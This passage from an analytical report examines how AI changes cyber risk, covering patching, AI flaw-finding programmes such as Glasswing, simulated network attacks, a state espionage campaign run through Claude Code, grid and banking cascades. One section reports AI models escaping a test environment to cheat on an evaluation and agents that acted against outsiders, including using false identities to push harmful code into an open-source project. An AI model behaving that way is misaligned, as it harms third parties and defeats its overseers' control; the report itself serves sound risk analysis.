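Whether installation follows the summation or the weakest-link rule depends on how machines are connected. Suppose 90 per cent of machines have the patch. If they belong to separate users, losses add up, so the patch has removed 90 per cent of the expected harm. If they are in office networks of 20 machines, and one unpatched machine lets an intruder reach the rest, a network is safe only when all 20 have the patch. If each machine updates independently, only 12 per cent of networks are safe. Even when 99 per cent of machines have the patch, 18 per cent of networks are still unsafe.

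A machine is protected from a flaw only if defenders find the flaw, developers write a patch, and the machine installs it. Suppose defenders find 80 per cent of flaws, developers patch half of those, and a typical machine installs 90 per cent of the patches. The machine is then protected from 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36 per cent, of the flaws. Finding every flaw would raise this only to 45 per cent, whereas patching every flaw that defenders find would raise it to 72 per cent.

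### When both sides search harder

Tools that find flaws help attackers as well as defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask who gains when both sides invest more. Their model counts zero days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero days is

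A × (N − D)/N

If software has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find ten, they will have about one in common, which leaves the attacker with nine zero days. The attacker has 25 zero days if each side finds 50 flaws, nine if each finds 90, and none if both find all 100. So as both sides invest more in finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender has missed. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps but a large enough one can cover the whole border. They doubt that it applies to missile defence, where interceptors can miss. If each interceptor fails 20 per cent of the time,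 then on average two of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and 20 of 100 get past 100.

The table extends their example of equal effort in two ways. The third column gives the chance of at least one zero day if each side finds each flaw independently. The last shows how many flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix only a quarter of those they find.

| Share of 100 flaws that each side finds | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one | Usable flaws if defenders fix a quarter of their finds |
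|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% | 9.8 |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% | 70 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 63% | 74 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | 75 |

If one zero day is enough to defeat the defender, the later, defensive stage helps little until defenders have found more than 99 per cent of the flaws. That stage may never come if defenders don't apply their fixes. In this example, when defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker until both have found every flaw.

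The model also assumes that the number of flaws is finite and that developers add no new ones during the search. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that flaws are running out. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, examined flaws whose age is known. Between July and October 2026, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025.

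Another assumption, that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, may be too pessimistic. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. This helps the defender only if the fix comes quickly. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended.

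### A guarantee for a fixed set of attacks

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove how long repeated testing takes to close every gap. They have in mind attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, but the argument applies to any fixed list of N attacks. It needs three conditions:

- In every round of testing, each attack that still works has a chance of at least ε (epsilon) of being discovered, whatever has happened before.
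- The defender repairs each discovered weakness by the next round.
- Later changes never undo a repair.

A given attack then survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that at least one attack survives can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most

N(1 − ε)ᵗ

With 1,000 attacks and ε at 5 per cent, this bound is 5.9 after 100 rounds. That is useless as a limit on a probability, which cannot exceed 1, but the bound also limits the average number of attacks left, so the defender has repaired at least 99.4 per cent of them on average. This would be excellent if losses added up, but if one attack is enough, the defender may still be almost certain to lose. The bound falls to 3.5 per cent after 200 rounds and below 1 per cent after 225.

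Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 14 rounds to the 225, but halving the chance of discovery raises the total to 455. Majumdar and Chavan also allow for repairs that sometimes fail. If only one in four repairs works, and the failed ones do no damage, the defender needs 916 rounds.

The guarantee fails when the set of attacks keeps growing. The defender may eventually block each attack, but there may never be a time when all of them are blocked. Suppose ten new attacks become possible each round, and the defender has a 5 per cent chance each round of finding and blocking each open one. The number of open attacks settles at about 200, where the defender blocks ten a round on average. Each attack stays open for an average of 20 rounds, yet an attacker still has about 200 to choose from at any time. AI systems have this problem because longer inputs and new tools make new attacks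 possible, and ordinary software has it whenever developers add code.

Software fixes also don't always reach the people who need them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) introduces research on "backport gaps", where a project has fixed a flaw in its main code but not in a released version.

Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks are much more efficient than repairs that stop one attack each. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, each round tests one of 1,000 attacks, chosen at random. Stopping the attacks one by one takes 7,485 rounds on average, but if they fall into 100 families of ten and each repair stops a family, it takes 519. Programming languages that prevent memory errors similarly block many attacks at once. Lbath and colleagues report that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per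 cent in 2025.

### What AI programmes have found and fixed

By 2025, AI systems were finding and patching real flaws in open-source software. Some of these systems were built for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The best-known programme is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, so they could search their own code and open-source software.

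Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. Outsiders can't check how many of the flaws the partners found have patches, because they can see only the open-source part of the work, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

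For that part, Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. The figures for 2 November cover findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

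The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review. Patches exist for 12 per cent of all reported flaws and fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates.

VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, calls the results "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compares only the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual findings with all 37,966 candidates. This is unfair to the maintainers, who have never heard of most of the candidates. VulnCheck also treats about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings.

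VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and rejected them. Anthropic's 94 per cent confirmation rate covers only reviewed findings, and includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Claude's severity ratings also look too high. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

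Lbath and colleagues compare several AI programmes by the share of their reports that led to a fix.

| Programme | Date of count | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
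| XBOW, through the bounty platform HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programmes that sent a few selected reports did much better than those that sent reports in bulk. But the programmes also differed in the software they searched and in the severity and age of the flaws they found, so selection may not fully explain the difference. The problem predates this use of AI, as developers fixed only 26 per cent of the reports from syzbot, an earlier automated system, within 90 days.

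### Has the bottleneck moved to repair?

Anthropic argues in its May update that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch software flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Górny (2026), a Linux packager, writes in *The next circle of security hell* that maintainers have to decide how serious each reported flaw is, and whether a proposed fix is valid or will break something else.

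AI can write patches too, and many Glasswing partners use it for this. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that repair will still take a lot of work, most of it after the patch is written. Developers have to check what the change might break, adapt it to every supported version and schedule a release, and then customers have to upgrade. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a breakdown of this work that would settle the question.

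Large software companies seem to be keeping up with the flaws reported to them. Mosk (2026) compared Glasswing companies with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from its models, in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* The Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese ones and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. These companies own the code, employ the people who can change it and decide when to release it.

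Lbath and colleagues likewise find little change in repair times. At the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' reports to vendors, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. But this median covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so a growing backlog of unfixed flaws wouldn't affect it.

If a volunteer can fix eight reported flaws a month and receives ten reports, the backlog grows by two a month. If AI raises the number of reports to 40, the backlog grows by 32 a month, and the volunteer still fixes only eight. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a similar queue in which overload also makes people worse at sorting reports, so faster discovery could even reduce the number of useful fixes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) therefore proposes judging open-source programmes by accepted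 fixes per hour of maintainers' time. By that measure, a report with a tested patch is worth far more than one without a patch.

The evidence suggests that repair has become the bottleneck for many open-source projects, but not for companies that search and fix their own code.

It is less clear how much the extra discoveries have reduced attacks. In Mosk's study, the share of Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. Defenders seem to have found mostly flaws that attackers weren't using. This fits the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which the two sides rarely find the same flaws. The work may still prevent later attacks, since attackers with better tools could have found those flaws too.

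Outside researchers also adjusted in a way that makes sense under best shot. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

### Organisations that patch late

Releasing a patch protects the people who install it but can increase the danger to everyone else, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview used public patches to write working attacks on browsers within hours. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, produced attacks on six Firefox releases from public information. Records of real attacks don't yet show a similar speed-up. For flaws that attackers exploit soon after disclosure, the median delay before the US government lists them as exploited has stayed between two and five days since 2022.

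Many organisations take much longer than that to install patches. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations", which also rely on old software and have few security staff. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

This neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers are scarce, and many small companies aren't worth their time. If an attack costs $1,000 in skilled labour and brings in $300 on average, nobody will launch it, even against a poorly protected company. If AI reduces the cost to $100, the same company becomes a profitable target. It may still underinvest in security, because its customers bear part of the harm when their data leaks.

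Murphy and Stone argue that such companies can take little reassurance from Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, because it assumes that defenders respond to the threat by investing. Even if a software supplier finds and patches every flaw in its product, a customer who installs none of the patches is no safer.

Suppliers can take the decision away from the customer by installing updates automatically. Lbath and colleagues report that among 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates reached half in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual ones. The faster updates clearly help separate users, whose losses add up.

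Silent updating helps less in a network that one unpatched machine can expose. If updates continued at the same rate and each machine updated independently, a network of 20 machines would have an even chance of being fully patched after about 132 days with silent updates and 200 with manual ones. A company that updates all its machines together can avoid most of that delay, though a faulty update would then reach them all at once.

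Automatic updates can't help if nobody writes patches any longer, as with software that its maker has abandoned. Government guidance recommends isolating such systems from the network, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of how well this works.

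## AI attacks on computer networks and physical infrastructure

An unpatched machine gives an attacker a way in, but the harm that follows depends on what lies behind it. Four questions help to decide which aggregation rule fits an attack:

- What does the attacker want? A spammer can use any machine, while a spy may want the designs of one particular company.
- How much does one success yield? A single breach may give the attacker everything or only a small share.
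- Does success spread? An intruder may be able to move from one machine to the rest, and one failure in a power grid may overload other equipment.
- How fast does the defender recover? A company can restore files from a backup within days, but it can never make stolen information secret again.

The weakest-link rule fits if one breach gives the attacker everything they want, or if the damage spreads faster than the defender can respond. If each breach gives the attacker only a small share of what they want and the damage doesn't spread, the losses add up.

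Recovery matters most in threshold systems, which survive a few losses but not many at once. Suppose a system has 30 sites and fails if three are down together. If each site is down for one random day a year, the chance that three or more are down on a given day is below 0.01 per cent. If slow repairs raise that to 30 days a year per site, the chance is 45 per cent. But an attacker can hit all 30 sites on the same morning, and fast repair then shortens the failure without preventing it.

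### One hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published Zero Energy, its hardest network test so far, in December 2026. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no route planted by the designers for the models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months on the test with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

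The table combines results for three OpenAI models from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Each model began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
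|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model had first completed an older AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. AISI reported at the time that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in three of ten attempts and finished 22 of the 32 steps on average.

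The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services sooner than AISI had intended. One standard Windows protection was off, and the latest updates were from before September 2026. Zorz adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment, unlike most companies' networks.

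Under these conditions, Zero Energy is a weakest-link system because the attacker wants control of only one section, can use any route to reach it, and keeps whatever it gains along the way. The result is strong evidence that careful configuration alone could not keep these models out of this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 78 per cent, it would have had about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

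It is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs faced the same design and the same setup error. Tests on real products give more mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones.

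The lack of active defenders makes generalising even harder. Suppose a security team has the same chance of stopping an intruder in every hour of the attack. If the team takes T hours on average to stop an intruder, one who needs t hours finishes with probability e^(−t/T). The table applies this formula to the times from Zero Energy.

| Team's average time to stop an intruder | Fastest run (5.3 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra's median (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra's median (42.6 hours) |
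|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 52% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 53% | 17% |
| 10 days | 98% | 94% | 84% |

Both Astra models succeeded every time in the test. The faster one would succeed about 30 times as often against a team that needs 8 hours to respond, but the difference in speed would hardly matter if the team needed ten days. An agent that had to avoid notice might work more slowly than these models did, and a defender could use AI to respond faster.

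An attacker could make one attempt on each of 1,000 companies for about $168,000 in model fees. The number of successful attacks would depend on how the companies' networks differ and how quickly their staff react, neither of which AISI measured. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, calls for tests that include active defenders.

### An espionage campaign against 30 organisations

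Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case with many real victims, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

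Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, one operator could run about 25 such tasks at once. The real number was probably lower because operators had to check Claude's findings, which were often overstated and sometimes invented.

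Such a campaign is weakest-link at the point of entry to each victim, and its damage may add up across victims. The agents looked for any usable way in and then used the access to reach other systems, and the victim could not restore the secrecy of anything they took. But the agents had to get through several stages in a row, so a network with good internal barriers could protect its data even if one machine was compromised.

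A breach can expose only some of a victim's secrets, as when a company loses one database but keeps another. Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which would have been pointless if one successful theft gave the group using it everything it wanted. The weakest-link rule therefore describes each secret better than the whole company.

The known facts fit fairly well with treating the damage as adding up across victims. Anthropic describes no case in which breaching one organisation gave access to another. If "a handful" means four, the group succeeded against 13 per cent of its targets, and each success added to what it knew. If the group had instead wanted a single document that all 30 organisations held, the same success rate at each, with independent outcomes, would have given it about a 99 per cent chance of getting it. Four breaches out of 30 could therefore be a modest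 result or a complete success, depending on what the group wanted.

Detection was best-shot, because one successful detection helped all the victims. All the attacks depended on Anthropic's AI service, so once the company noticed the operation, it could act against the whole campaign. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. This protection would not exist against a group that ran a downloadable model on its own computers.

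Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so its report cannot show how common such campaigns are or what share of them are stopped.

### Agents that leave their tests

In 2026, AI companies and testers also disclosed intrusions that nobody had ordered. In July, OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*). OpenAI later found that the models had reached more outside services than it first reported, including customers' systems at other AI infrastructure providers (ThaiCERT, 2026, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*).

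AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 19 in all. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

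In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and used false identities to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

These agents targeted outsiders' systems only as a means of finishing a task, so the value of an organisation's own data did not predict whether it would become a target. Most of the actions could have done only limited, separate harm. The attempt on the open-source project could have done wider harm, because a harmful change there could have reached everyone who installed the software.

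AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

For the organisation that runs the tests, containment is a weakest-link problem if one bad run can do serious harm. About 8 per cent of the runs went wrong. That rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to 0.008 per cent, to bring the chance of any bad run in 122 below 1 per cent. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but they were not, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible within the rules. AISI doesn't know how often such behaviour would occur under other conditions, or how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

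### The N-1 rule and cascading blackouts

A computer network's owner may discover only after a breach that one machine could bring down the rest. Power grid operators look for such weaknesses in advance. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N components must keep working after it loses any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a power station.

Suppose three lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, supply a city that uses 180. Each carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the city keeps its power, so the grid meets the N-1 rule. If the city used 240 megawatts, the loss of one line would put 120 on each of the others. Both would overload and disconnect to prevent damage, and the city would lose all its power. The N-1 limit for these three lines is therefore 200 megawatts.

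The N-1 rule also governs what operators do after a failure. With two lines left, the city can draw only 100 megawatts if the grid is to survive another loss. The operators must get the other 80 megawatts elsewhere, for example from a local power station, or cut demand. Until they do, the next failure will cause a blackout. The rule thus makes the grid a threshold system with a time limit, in which two failures within ten minutes would cause a blackout but two a week apart may do no harm.

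Designing a grid to survive the loss of any one component works well against accidents, because independent failures rarely happen close together in both place and time. An attacker can cause failures that do. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs. Most pairs are harmless because the components are far apart or have little effect on each other, but an attacker who understands the grid can look for the harmful ones.

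The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada was an accident, but it shows how losses spread. Alarm software in an Ohio control room failed, so the operators did not realise how much trouble the grid was in. Several lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, until they and many power stations disconnected automatically. The final stage took only minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

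Under the four-part test, a cascade of this kind nearly follows the weakest-link rule once the grid has lost its safety margin. One more failure is then enough to trigger a cascade that spreads faster than people can respond. The size of the cascade has little to do with the size of the component that failed first.

### Thirty small sites in Poland

Attackers struck Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather. Their targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that generates electricity and supplies heat to almost half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson and says it believes their purpose was purely destructive.

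The attackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms and cut the farms' communication with the companies that run the local grids, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska writes that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, but that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Under the N-1 rule, a grid must be able to survive the loss of its largest power station unit, so it keeps reserves for a sudden shortfall of that size. If the largest unit supplies 1,000 megawatts and each farm supplies 20, all 30 farms together supply 600. An attacker would need to disable more than 50 such farms to exceed the reserve. Losses add up until that point but could start a cascade beyond it, so the damage from small sites can't be assumed to stay additive when one attacker can reach many of them.

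CERT Polska's analysis of the attacks on the wind and solar farms does not support the Polish digital affairs minister's statement that the country had come very close to a blackout. The attack on the large heat and power plant was a more serious danger to the public. The attackers had stolen sensitive information from the plant's network during a long infiltration, with suspicious activity going back to March. When they launched a program to destroy the plant's data, its security software blocked it. If that attack had succeeded, it might have affected people's safety more than all 30 successful attacks on the farms combined.

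The campaign did cause one outage. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that attackers had also reached a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents, where they stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and homes kept their heating.

The farms' effects on the grid were additive, but the farms were not independent targets. All of them allowed remote access without a second proof of identity, and many devices still had their factory passwords. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many of them. Where a control computer had a different password, the attackers failed to get in and the computer was not damaged.

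The attackers' identity is disputed. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Water supplies and shared repair teams

Losses from attacks on water systems should add up across towns, because these systems are usually more separate than power grids. A failed pump in one town doesn't overload the pumps in another, and storage tanks give operators time that they wouldn't have on a grid. Operators can also run many waterworks by hand. In 2023, a group linked to Iran broke into the same make of controller at several American water utilities, and one utility in Pennsylvania switched to manual operation.

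The total harm from attacks on several towns is not a simple sum if the towns depend on the same people for repairs. Suppose 20 towns each have a day's water in their tanks, and one specialist team needs 12 hours to repair a town's controls. If the attacks come a day apart, nobody runs out of water. If all 20 come at once, the team can restore only two towns before the tanks are empty, and the other 18 lose their supply, even though no failure has spread from one town to another.

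More teams would help, and so would manual controls that local staff can use without waiting for a specialist.

### What AI agents change

The evidence so far comes from simulations, one well-described campaign and a few incidents during testing. The table separates what researchers and investigators have seen from what others may reasonably infer.

| Change | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | A median of $168 for a simulated network without active defenders | Attacks on many less valuable organisations will become profitable |
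| Simultaneous attacks | One group used AI agents against about 30 organisations, several at a time | Attackers could overwhelm shared repair teams or a grid's reserves |
| Reuse of one flaw | Agents used what earlier agents had left behind | One discovery could expose many sites before their owners can react |

#### Cost

If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 15 per cent chance of succeeding against a company whose team stops intruders in 8 hours on average, each success would cost at most about $1,150 in model fees. That is far less than many companies would lose, but an attacker also has to pay people, hide the operation and turn the access into money. In the contests where one breach is enough, lowering only the attacker's costs made defenders give up more often. Whether real companies will do the same is unknown.

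One long attempt at AISI's older network simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. A cheaper model may still cost more per success if it rarely finishes. Downloadable models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on that simulation. If the gap stayed the same, downloadable models, which anyone can run without safeguards, would match the Astra results during 2027, but AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether they will reproduce the most recent advances.

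Money probably matters less for attacks on power grids. A state that wants to damage a rival's grid can afford the attack, but people who understand industrial equipment are scarce. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. This suggests that AI could replace some of that expertise, but it doesn't show that an agent could work out which combination of equipment losses would bring down a real grid.

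#### Simultaneous attacks

The agents in the espionage campaign made thousands of requests at peak times, often several per second, which no human team could have matched. But attackers could already cause damage in many places at once by gaining access in advance and waiting. In Poland, the attackers changed settings on one control computer on 8 December, three weeks before the destruction began. AI agents would mainly let fewer people prepare such an attack in less time, which would also give defenders fewer days to notice the preparation.

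#### Reuse of one flaw

RAND observed one AI model building on a break-in by a different, earlier model, which saved time and money. AI can also find flaws that many sites share. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) links one set of flaws found in connected devices to the continuing weakness of critical infrastructure.

The destruction in Poland seems to have been partly automatic. When it failed on one device in a section of a site's network, it did not continue to the next. An AI agent might have worked out what went wrong and continued. If so, small differences between sites would give less protection than they did in December 2025. This is an inference, since nobody has reported such an attack on a power company.

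The US cybersecurity agency CISA thinks the new AI attack tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*. The consultancy argues that owners of industrial equipment, who often can't install a patch within days, should concentrate on taking the equipment off the public internet. Attackers then have no chance to try, however little effort an attempt would take. The NCSC expects a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and the many that don't.

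Separate passwords at each site would still help, though now mainly by making an attack more likely to be noticed. If 30 farms each have their own password, an attacker has to obtain 30 passwords instead of one. At $168 per attempt, 30 attempts would cost only about $5,000, which would no longer deter many attackers. But if each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of alerting somebody, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one did, and the first farm to notice could warn the rest.

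## AI attacks on finance and public information

The damage at 30 small energy sites in Poland added up without causing a wider grid failure, because the total stayed below the grid's reserve. Finance and public information have similar thresholds. Fraud losses add up across customers, but a bank fails once enough depositors withdraw their money. Changes of mind add up across voters, but a few hundred votes can decide an election.

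### Fraud against individual customers

A criminal who tricks one saver out of $20,000 gains no access to the next saver's money, so losses from fraud follow the summation rule. In 2025, the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Losses were 26 per cent higher than in 2024 and averaged about $20,700 per complaint.

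For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses, and their average loss of about $39,900 was nearly twice the overall average.

This doesn't mean that AI doubles what a criminal can steal. About $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams are expensive with or without AI. They cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025, more than any other type of crime on the FBI's list. Criminals who used business email to redirect payments took $3 billion.

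The FBI says the AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a good imitation of a relative's voice is hard to detect. But the figures also include money that criminals would have stolen without AI, and nobody knows how much.

AI mainly removes the limit on how many people a fraudster can deceive at once. A program can keep up thousands of false friendships where a person can manage only a few, and under summation each one that succeeds adds to the total loss. Partial defences are also worth having, since a bank that blocks half of all fraudulent transfers prevents roughly half of the losses.

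### When a large bank cannot send payments

A bank that stops making payments can harm banks that nobody has attacked. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, simulated this using 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it.

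In the simulation, an attack stops one of these five banks from sending payments for a whole day, though it can still receive them. Suppose banks A and B each start the day with reserves of 50 and owe each other 40. Normally both end the day with 50. If A can't send, B still pays its 40 and ends with 10, while A has 90. The total is still 100, but B can't use the 40 that A owes it. Eisenbach and colleagues call the attacked bank a "liquidity black hole".

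A bank counted as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fell far enough below their usual level. On average, an attack on one of the top five banks impaired only 6 per cent of the other institutions. But these held 38 per cent of the assets, because the largest banks mostly pay one another. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), the average is 31 per cent of the network.

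The damage also depends on when the attack comes and how long it lasts. An attacker who knew the worst date for a particular bank could cause 38 per cent more impairment than one who knew nothing. If the attack continued, the total shortfall would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.

Banks might make the damage worse by holding back their own payments to save money. If they do, the number of impaired banks hardly rises, but the missing payments can exceed 2.5 times the daily output of the US economy.

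Among the five largest banks, the system is close to weakest-link, since an attacker needs to stop only one of them to cause widespread trouble. Among small banks, it behaves like a threshold system. Eisenbach and colleagues found that on 9 per cent of days, there was a group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each that would impair at least one of the largest institutions if the whole group stopped paying. When they included banks with up to $50 billion, such a group existed on 40 per cent of days.

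An impaired bank in this simulation is short of reserves, which is much less serious than being bankrupt. The Federal Reserve could lend it the missing money, but the main scenario leaves out such loans. In a real case in November 2023, ransomware stopped the American brokerage of ICBC, a large Chinese bank, from settling US government bond trades normally. The brokerage temporarily owed another bank about $9 billion, which ICBC helped it repay, and the bond market kept working.

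The simulation also assumes that the attack has already succeeded, so it can't show whether AI makes such an attack more likely.

### Suppliers that many banks share

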